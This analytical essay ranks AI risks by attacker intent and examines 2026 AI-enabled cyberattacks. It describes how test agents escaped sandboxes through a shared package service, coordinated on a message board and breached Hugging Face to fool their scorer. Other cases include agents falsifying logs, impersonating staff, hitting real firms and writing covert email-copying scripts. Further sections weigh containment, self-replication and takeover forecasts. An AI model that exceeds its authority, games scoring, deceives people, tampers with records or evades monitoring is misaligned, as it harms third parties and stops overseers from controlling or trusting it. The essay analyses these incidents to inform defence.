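Other analysts defended the use of ordinary probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, a book chapter by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, points out that such analysis has been a major tool for assessing risk for more than 30 years. Ezell had argued in an earlier article that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine. In this view, an analyst who is unsure what an attacker will do can express that doubt as a probability,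 as with any other uncertain event.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may be more than the analyst knows and may include the analyst's report. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts ranked as most likely do not happen, whatever order the experts put them in.

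A secret ranking can also mislead. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and either could kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. Because B is more likely to succeed, an analyst using ordinary methods would predict that the attacker will choose it and recommend protecting heavily against it.

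But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then:

heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light protection against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender should now protect against both attacks, although the original estimates of 30 and 60 per cent were correct. AI can automate such research, as in GAO's case of June 2026. A defender who doesn't know how well the attackers can test their methods can't assign a single probability to each attack.

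Brown and Cox suggest considering every set of probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, had already proposed a method in which the estimated threat changes as targets receive protection. These approaches account for the attacker's reaction, but they need their own assumptions. The division between companies A and B was best only against an attacker who wanted to cause the greatest expected loss. If he wanted publicity, another division might have been better. Intent is therefore still hard to estimate, even when a game replaces the attack probabilities.

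The nine cyber models include no such reaction. Murray and colleagues estimated what AI would do for attackers but held defences constant, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Each model also has its own number of attackers, so if a gang switched from large companies to small ones, the risk would fall in one model without automatically rising in the other.

### Capability and attacks in 2026

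AI's measured skill at hacking has grown quickly. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench puzzles, according to Murray and colleagues, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. The models that prompted the American executive order of June 2026 were even more capable. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organisations' systems during security evaluations.

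Some of the scepticism of 2025 now looks dated. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that when people give an AI a general task such as breaking into a network, "the results aren't great". The break-ins of 2026 weaken that objection, although most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Greater capability alone doesn't refute Halstead's separate point that cyberattacks have historically caused modest damage.

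By 22 September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. That week, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.

An attacker's AI system gets a clear signal of success, and if an exploit fails, it can try another with little loss. A defender's system often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. The defender's system also works on equipment that people are using. A bad patch can shut down the company, so a person has to approve each important change, which slows the defence.

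Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to find and repair flaws before they release their software. This is compatible with Chismon's argument, which is about systems already in use that a hospital or bank can't easily shut down. Attackers could have the advantage for years while organisations continue to run old software.

Several factors could explain why attacks had not risen as fast as capability. In the nine models, attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, but developers had restricted some of the strongest AI models. The patches may have closed flaws before criminals could use them. Criminals who can already get in with stolen passwords also have less need for an AI model that finds new flaws.

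Later counts show more ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Four security and research companies published figures in October and November.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Claimed attacks or victims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | July to September | 2,627 | Up 61% on a year earlier |
| Check Point | July to September | 2,830 | Highest quarter on record |
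| Nord Security | July to September | 2,894 | Up 50% on a year earlier, 8.6% on the previous quarter |
| NCC Group | October | 1,049 | Up 23% on September |

These figures qualify the September report, at least for ransomware, because attacks were well above the level of a year earlier. Nord's increase over the previous quarter was smaller, at 8.6 per cent. October's jump also followed a fall in Check Point's count from 1,042 in August to 824 in September. NCC Group's October figure is close to Check Point's for August, although the two companies count separately and may not include the same attacks.

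Ransomware counts depend heavily on what criminals claim. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted. The others aren't necessarily false, since many victims prefer to say nothing. But one gang published a batch of apparently older cases in July, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Help Net Security, 2026). Gangs also tend to publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so the lists can grow when fewer victims pay, even if there are no more attacks.

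Researchers disagree about why ransomware attacks rose. NCC Group links the rise to AI that quickly finds flaws and combines them into a route of attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that Nord Security instead attributes it to the market's recovery after police action suppressed ransomware in 2025, and to two leading gangs competing for members and victims. These gangs had begun stealing data without encrypting it, which is faster.

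Nord also found that criminals were still getting in through stolen passwords, accounts without a second proof of identity, and unpatched flaws. If AI-discovered flaws were the main cause of the rise, one would expect more break-ins to begin with previously unknown flaws. Nord's evidence therefore counts somewhat against NCC Group's explanation, although AI could help a gang use old methods on more victims. A headline such as CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) can't settle the question without a definition of "linked", which could cover anything from a translated email to an attack AI ran by itself.

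More attacks do not necessarily mean larger losses. Help Net Security reports that the average ransom payment fell by 45 per cent in a quarter, while the median rose by 167 per cent. If the number of attacks rose by 8.6 per cent in the same quarter and the same share of victims paid, the total paid would have fallen by about 40 per cent. Ransoms are only part of the losses, since a company that refuses to pay may still spend millions on repairs.

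### Evidence that would settle the matter

Lists of victims reflect three of the inputs in the nine models: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and how often they succeed. A 60 per cent rise in listed victims could come from any of them. Analysts can't find out which by counting the gangs' names. Check Point counted 117 active names in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, but NCC Group warns that a new name may belong to experienced criminals.

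Better evidence would include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Organisations could report both to an agency or insurer that used the same definitions every year, and investigators could record which steps involved AI and whether a person had previously done that work. Murray and colleagues also want controlled studies that compare attackers' success with and without AI. Such studies are practical for phishing but hardly practical for espionage by a leading state, and they can only test existing models.

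Forecasters would also have to commit to their estimates in advance, for example by publishing a 90 per cent range for each input in each type of attack, along with the defences they expected organisations to adopt. A year later, they could compare the ranges with what happened. If about 90 per cent of the results fell within the ranges, and attacks ranked higher usually caused more damage, there would be good reason to trust the method for those attacks. If attackers repeatedly moved to targets ranked low, Cox's objection would matter more than any lack of data.

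That test would still cover only cyberattacks. To rank them against accidents or misaligned AI, analysts would have to measure all these harms on the same scale. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, so a death in a hospital whose computers had failed would count only if someone assigned it a dollar value.

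## Whether ordinary security measures would contain a misaligned AI

A company that distrusts an insider usually keeps him away from systems he doesn't need, limits his permissions and monitors what he does. AI companies use the same measures on AI agents, but these failed in several tests in 2026, when agents got into real organisations' computers although nobody had told them to. Many security specialists think the companies had applied the measures badly, but some AI developers expect even well-applied measures to become less effective as agents become more skilled.

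### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The largest break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The victim, Hugging Face, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full ability.

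Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, and they found flaws in it that they could use to escape their sandboxes.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood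 Research.

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet and posted them for the other agents. Over the next three days the agents used these details, along with flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about, to run their own commands on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

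OpenAI noticed on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet. It had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The service crashed a week later, and the security team fixed the flaws it had found. But the people leading that response did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

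*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which at first looked to them like an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported.

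Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' written reasoning, and they reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents gained nothing from the attack.

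The transcripts are unusually good evidence about motive, because people who investigate a human spy can seldom read his reasoning, but they still have limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they noted. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help analyse the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out.

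Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was a solution. Another wrote that agents should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but a third then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The researchers found that three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

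At least a fifth of the agents in the researchers' dataset showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all minor. In every case the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the staff. This is only slightly reassuring, because a security team that relied on the same records would also be fooled.

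### Anthropic, the British tests, Meta and Google

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional target but reached a real business with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. Anthropic later added a case in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

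Anthropic was missing a more basic safeguard because it had left its models connected, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of their isolation. Opus 4.7 may simply have followed its instructions against the wrong company. That explanation fits the research model less well, because the accounts it attacked were unrelated to its exercise.

The British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents deceived people to get the results they were seeking, a motive that resembles the one at OpenAI. The testers had deliberately left internet access open, so little except the models' own restraint kept them from reaching real people.

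Meta also disclosed that an agent had left a test environment and reached an outside organisation. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five such cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about July and August. Google's models also got into real systems during security evaluations that summer.

In a later case, in October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents using a Google model to obtain the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. The problems supposedly belonged to a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential evaluation logs, and some posed as Epoch staff. Epoch set up a channel for the agents to write to real employees, and received 487 messages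 in three hours.

Nothing had kept the agents away from the live site. When the researchers moved them to a copy of it, some recognised the substitution and found the real server again, according to the Russian site andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently. The researchers had deliberately given the agents their motive.

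### Skilled intruders without hostility

Singer's formula calculates perceived threat by multiplying capability by intent. The July agents had plenty of capability, since they found previously unknown flaws in more than one company's software. But no investigator found any wish to hurt Hugging Face. If intent means hostility, the formula puts the perceived threat close to zero, which is clearly wrong.

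A security analyst would reply that a ransomware gang has no grudge against its victims either, but will break in to get money. If intent means being willing to break in for some other purpose, the agents score high on it and the formula works again. The rest of the adversary template also fits what they did after 8 July. They looked for weak points, shared tools, returned by another route when OpenAI closed the first, and tried to hide what they had done.

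The template would have been much less useful for predicting the attack. Hugging Face could expect criminals to want money and competitors to want its data. But an analyst who listed everyone with a reason to break in would probably not have thought of AI models that were being tested by another company and had a motive related to how the test was scored.

The motive came from the test, so OpenAI could also weaken it by changing the test, which police can't do with a gang's desire for money. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. If an agent could earn credit by correctly reporting that a task had no solution, it would have less reason to look for one elsewhere.

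On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, was reset, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected but was not certain that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. If so, training meant to protect against outside attackers led the agent to behave like a hostile insider.

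### The case that better security would have been enough

In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, argues that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, head of threat intelligence at the security firm SentinelOne, takes the break-ins seriously but complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". He would rather companies hardened their systems.

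OpenAI's own record gives them considerable support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The table pairs the main weaknesses with ordinary remedies.

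| Weakness at OpenAI | Ordinary remedy | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes shared a package service that could reach the internet | Give each group of agents its own copy, with no outside connection | Removes the agents' main route out and their meeting place |
| Agents shared one login that let them write to the service | Separate logins that allow only reading | Prevents the first messages in May, but not the July message board, which needed no login |
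| Staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June | Stop any run that triggers such an alarm until someone has explained it | Ends that run two weeks before the attack |
| The safeguards in OpenAI's public products were off | Keep a separate monitor on, even while measuring hacking skill | Catches the attack early, since OpenAI says its production safeguards would have recognised it as unsafe |

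Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in August. In a statement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, recommended established security fundamentals and called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected. He also warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". OpenAI had detected its agents six days after they finished with Hugging Face. But Whitehouse also referred to "human-like deceptive behaviour", so he did not treat the agents as ordinary faulty software.

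California has turned this reading into a legal claim. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His complaint, which no court has tested, also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

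Hartman accepts that controls reduce capability and speed, which may help explain why companies leave them out. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 100. A rule that automatically stops every flagged run would end about 100 harmless runs a day. If people review each alarm first, the harmless runs can continue, but an escaped agent also keeps running until someone reviews its alarm. A company racing its competitors has a reason to choose human review, so companies may not use an effective measure even when one exists.

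### The case that containment will weaken

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a more alarming lesson from the Hugging Face incident. In a September essay, he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* quotes the passage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who were more restrained, but who also said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

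The dates of the attack are better evidence for this view than its size. OpenAI repaired the package service on 5 and 6 July and restarted its tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found a different way through. Criminals adapt to defences in the same way, and these agents adapted within about a day.

OpenAI then strengthened its defences, but on 20 September another agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If the complaint is accurate, monitoring had improved greatly since July, when detection took eleven days. But the isolation had still failed, and nothing stopped the run automatically once the escape was detected.

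Agents that share discoveries are also much harder to contain than agents that work alone. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are fully separate, about one escapes on average. If they can share what they find, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out, and all 1,200 can then use it. Specialists could answer that this is a reason to separate the agents properly, which is an ordinary security measure.

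OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed network settings and passed data to one another without permission. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it led to higher scores. A company that trains its models this way may be making them better at getting past its security even as it strengthens that security. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

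Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with agents taking over the AI company first. She expected that within about six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep unauthorised copies running inside such a company. The percentage is an impression, since nobody can measure how close an incident is to a takeover. The agents also got in one another's way and spent days on a plan that could not have improved their scores.

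But the outside investigators did not examine the episode that matters most to Cotra's argument, in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the public evidence could not rule out unauthorised copies there, although he doubted that the agents had made any. An independent account of the episode could considerably strengthen or weaken Cotra's case.

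### Whether a model could run somewhere else

Some takeover scenarios depend on a model copying itself beyond its owner's reach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said people could not "unplug" an advanced model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replied that there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this. He said the models need machines that are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost entirely in data centres.

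The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so Tait's point holds for the largest models on ordinary devices. A model with 30 billion parameters, at 4 bits each, needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold.

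His argument doesn't cover an agent that stays in a data centre. The July agents attacked Hugging Face while their models ran on OpenAI's own machines. They also took control of a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. A model with administrator access to a research cluster might have suitable hardware without having to move.

Hardware needs also fall as small models improve. If a skill needs a trillion parameters today and the required size halves every year, the skill would need only about 31 billion parameters in five years. If the size halves every six months, it would reach that level in two and a half years.

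Anthropic made a version of this reply in October. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that, in the company's experiments, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves across computers. They struggled to complete the whole process reliably, but did replicate across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could pool the computing power of many cheap hijacked devices, and that at the historical rate of improvement they might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026.

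Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, did not consider getting a small model to run on cheap televisions a security crisis, and he saw some "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the post was better read as a hypothetical than a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely such an event is.

The reply does not refute Tait's claim about the *most capable* models. It considers weaker models instead, which might spread more easily, but defenders could use much stronger models to find and remove them. A network of televisions would also be slow, because the devices would have to keep exchanging data over home internet connections. Even so, a worm that improvises new ways into devices could do a lot of damage without being the most capable model.

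Ciaran Martin said Amodei's larger claim was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break into so many systems, survive there or escape law enforcement. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Numa Dhamani, of the security firm iVerify, asked what it would mean to "take over" an internet made up of so many networks. These are fair objections to a forecast about the entire internet, but they don't rule out a smaller disaster. Rahul Madduluri, of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

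Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, sees the need for models and computing power as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can cut off access, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computers. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment in July, but it would first have had to know what they were doing.

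### Containment tests and incident rates

A containment test could distinguish between the two explanations. Outside testers would put agents in a sandbox with all the recommended measures, give them tasks that include impossible ones, and count how many escape. They would repeat the test with each new model, leaving the defences unchanged. The results would favour Hartman and Guerrero-Saade if almost no agents escaped in any generation, and Amodei if the number of escapes rose with newer models.

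The test would have to be large. If 122 independent runs produced no escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and at that rate about 480 of every 20,000 would escape. Testers would need about 60,000 runs without an escape to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 20,000.

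Incident rates after companies improve their controls would also help, but existing counts depend heavily on what people include. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control and told investigators of more than 80. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8 per cent above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the number of agents companies were running grew by more than that over the same period, reported incidents per agent fell.

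Investigators also need time to find the cause of each failure. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, although Mullin was 98 per cent certain the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

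TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every AI company. These evaluators could run containment tests if companies gave them enough access. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway went further in September, calling for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them.

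The developers' forecasts have dates, so outsiders can check them. Cotra's six months last until about the end of February 2027, and Amodei's period runs from March to September. Anthropic's estimate for small models has the earliest date, the end of 2026. An outside team could test that estimate on a realistic but sealed network, with defenders trying to shut the model down.

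## How much AI harm has an attacker behind it

A ranking based only on human adversaries would leave out much of the harm AI can cause. It would have missed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody ordered. In a public database of AI incidents, more than half of the cases with a label for intent are unintentional. When experts judged 24 AI risks in late 2025, only one of the five they rated most severe always requires a person who deliberately uses AI as a weapon.

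### Counting incidents by intent

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. In August 2026, 988 of its incidents had a label for intent.

| Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Other | 12 | 1% |

These labels come from a scheme that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised to classify the causes of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. A separate label records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm. The labels do not directly show how many incidents had an attacker. The table applies the scheme to five examples.

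| Incident | Probable labels | Human attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer clones a manager's voice to steal money | Human, intentional | Yes |
| A triage system underrates a rare illness | AI, unintentional | No |
| An employer uses AI to watch staff in their homes | Human, intentional | No |
| AI agents break into a company to learn how a scoring program works | AI, intentional | No |
| A stranger's hidden instruction makes a chatbot leak a customer list | Human, intentional, or AI, unintentional | Yes |

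The employer and AI agent cases would raise the intentional count, although neither involves a human attacker. The chatbot leak could lower it if the labeler focuses on the chatbot's mistake rather than the stranger who caused it.

Many incidents also have no label for intent. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database's numbering had reached 1,470 by the end of April 2026. If each number stands for one incident, at least 482 were unlabelled in August. Depending on how many of those were intentional, the intentional share of all 1,470 could be from 28 to 61 per cent.

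MIT's incident tracker isn't an independent check, because it takes its cases from the same database. It relies on language models to classify them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that careful human review is becoming impractical as reports accumulate.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified them by cause, intent and timing. The share of intentional risks in such a collection measures what writers pay attention to. If ten frameworks mention voice-cloning fraud and one mentions faulty triage, fraud gets ten entries and triage gets one, regardless of which harms more people.

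### Cases that never reach the database

Daniel Atherton, who works on the database, told Time that all the world's reporting covers "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Journalists write about only some incidents, and not all of those reach the database. The European Union and California require AI developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities.

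The missing cases could shift the balance either way. Companies often don't disclose break-ins, and victims had confirmed fewer than a tenth of the ransomware attacks that Comparitech counted for the third quarter of 2026. Accidents can go unnoticed even by the people they hurt. For example, a patient who waits too long for a doctor may never learn that an AI system set the order of the queue. Newspapers also favor novelty, so they report the first criminal to impersonate a finance director on a video call but probably not the routine wrong answers of a benefits office's chatbot.

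Incident databases also miss slow harms, because these involve no single event that anyone could report. For example, a supermarket chain's managers might gradually lose the skill to order stock. A database will therefore contain little of the harm that comes from competition and dependence, even if its editors find every case that journalists cover.

Counts also don't measure the size of each harm. The 416 intentional incidents would do more total damage than the 560 unintentional ones if they were, on average, more than 1.35 times as harmful (560 ÷ 416). That is a small difference when one attack on the scale of NotPetya, at $10 billion, costs as much as 10,000 accidents at $1 million each. MIT's researchers score severity separately from cause, but Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher there, told Time that patterns across the whole database are very hard to see because it mixes self-driving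 cars with chatbots and other technologies.

Harm without an attacker is common enough in these records that a security team can't treat it as rare, but the 57 per cent figure is little help in judging which kind of harm does more damage.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Past incidents can't show how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) therefore asked experts to estimate it. Their Delphi study had 272 participants from 37 countries, mostly from universities and other research organisations. It ran over three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

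For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. She might give 10 points to "negligible", 20 to "minor", 30 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 15 to "catastrophic". Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would then be 15 per cent. Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 gives her average severity:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15

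A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates for current trends, assuming that companies and governments would add no further measures against AI risks, and another assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, in order of their chance of catastrophe under current trends. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

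| Risk | Current trends | With mitigation | Needs a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | Not always |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | Yes |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | No |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | No |

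Three of the five can occur without an attacker. Power could become concentrated in the companies that own the best AI systems even if they broke no law. Competitive dynamics are the pressures that lead careful developers and states to release unsafe systems. "False information" here means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, because the researchers put deliberate propaganda in a separate category.

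"Dangerous capabilities" is harder to classify. The category covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive, hack, design weapons or copy themselves. A terrorist might misuse these abilities, a misaligned system might use them on its own, or the system might fail. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave one probability for the whole category, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5 per cent they attributed to human attackers.

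An adversary-only ranking would thus keep only the weapons and cyberattacks category and part of the dangerous capabilities category from the top five. A security team that also counted a misaligned AI as an adversary would keep more of the dangerous capabilities and add misalignment, a separate category with about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under current trends. It would still omit concentrated power, competition and false information.

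Only four of the 24 categories in the full list clearly depend on someone hostile: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, fraud, and attacks on AI systems. This count is weak evidence, though, because it depends on how the researchers divided the subject. Listing biological weapons, drones and hacking separately would have raised the count without changing the actual danger.

### How far to trust the Delphi ranking

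The confidence intervals overlap too much to show whether weapons and cyberattacks are more likely to cause a catastrophe than concentrated power or competition. Experts also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so different people judged different risks. Between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each. Weapons specialists may worry more about weapons than other people do, and economists more about inequality, so some of the differences in ratings may be due to who rated each risk.

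One question avoided this problem by letting everyone choose up to three top concerns from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentrated power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Risks involving attackers therefore did slightly better when everyone voted, but far worse than in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, where 72 per cent put adversarial misuse in their top three. The gap is partly due to the respondents' different professions and partly because that survey listed misuse as one broad option, while the Delphi study split it among several.

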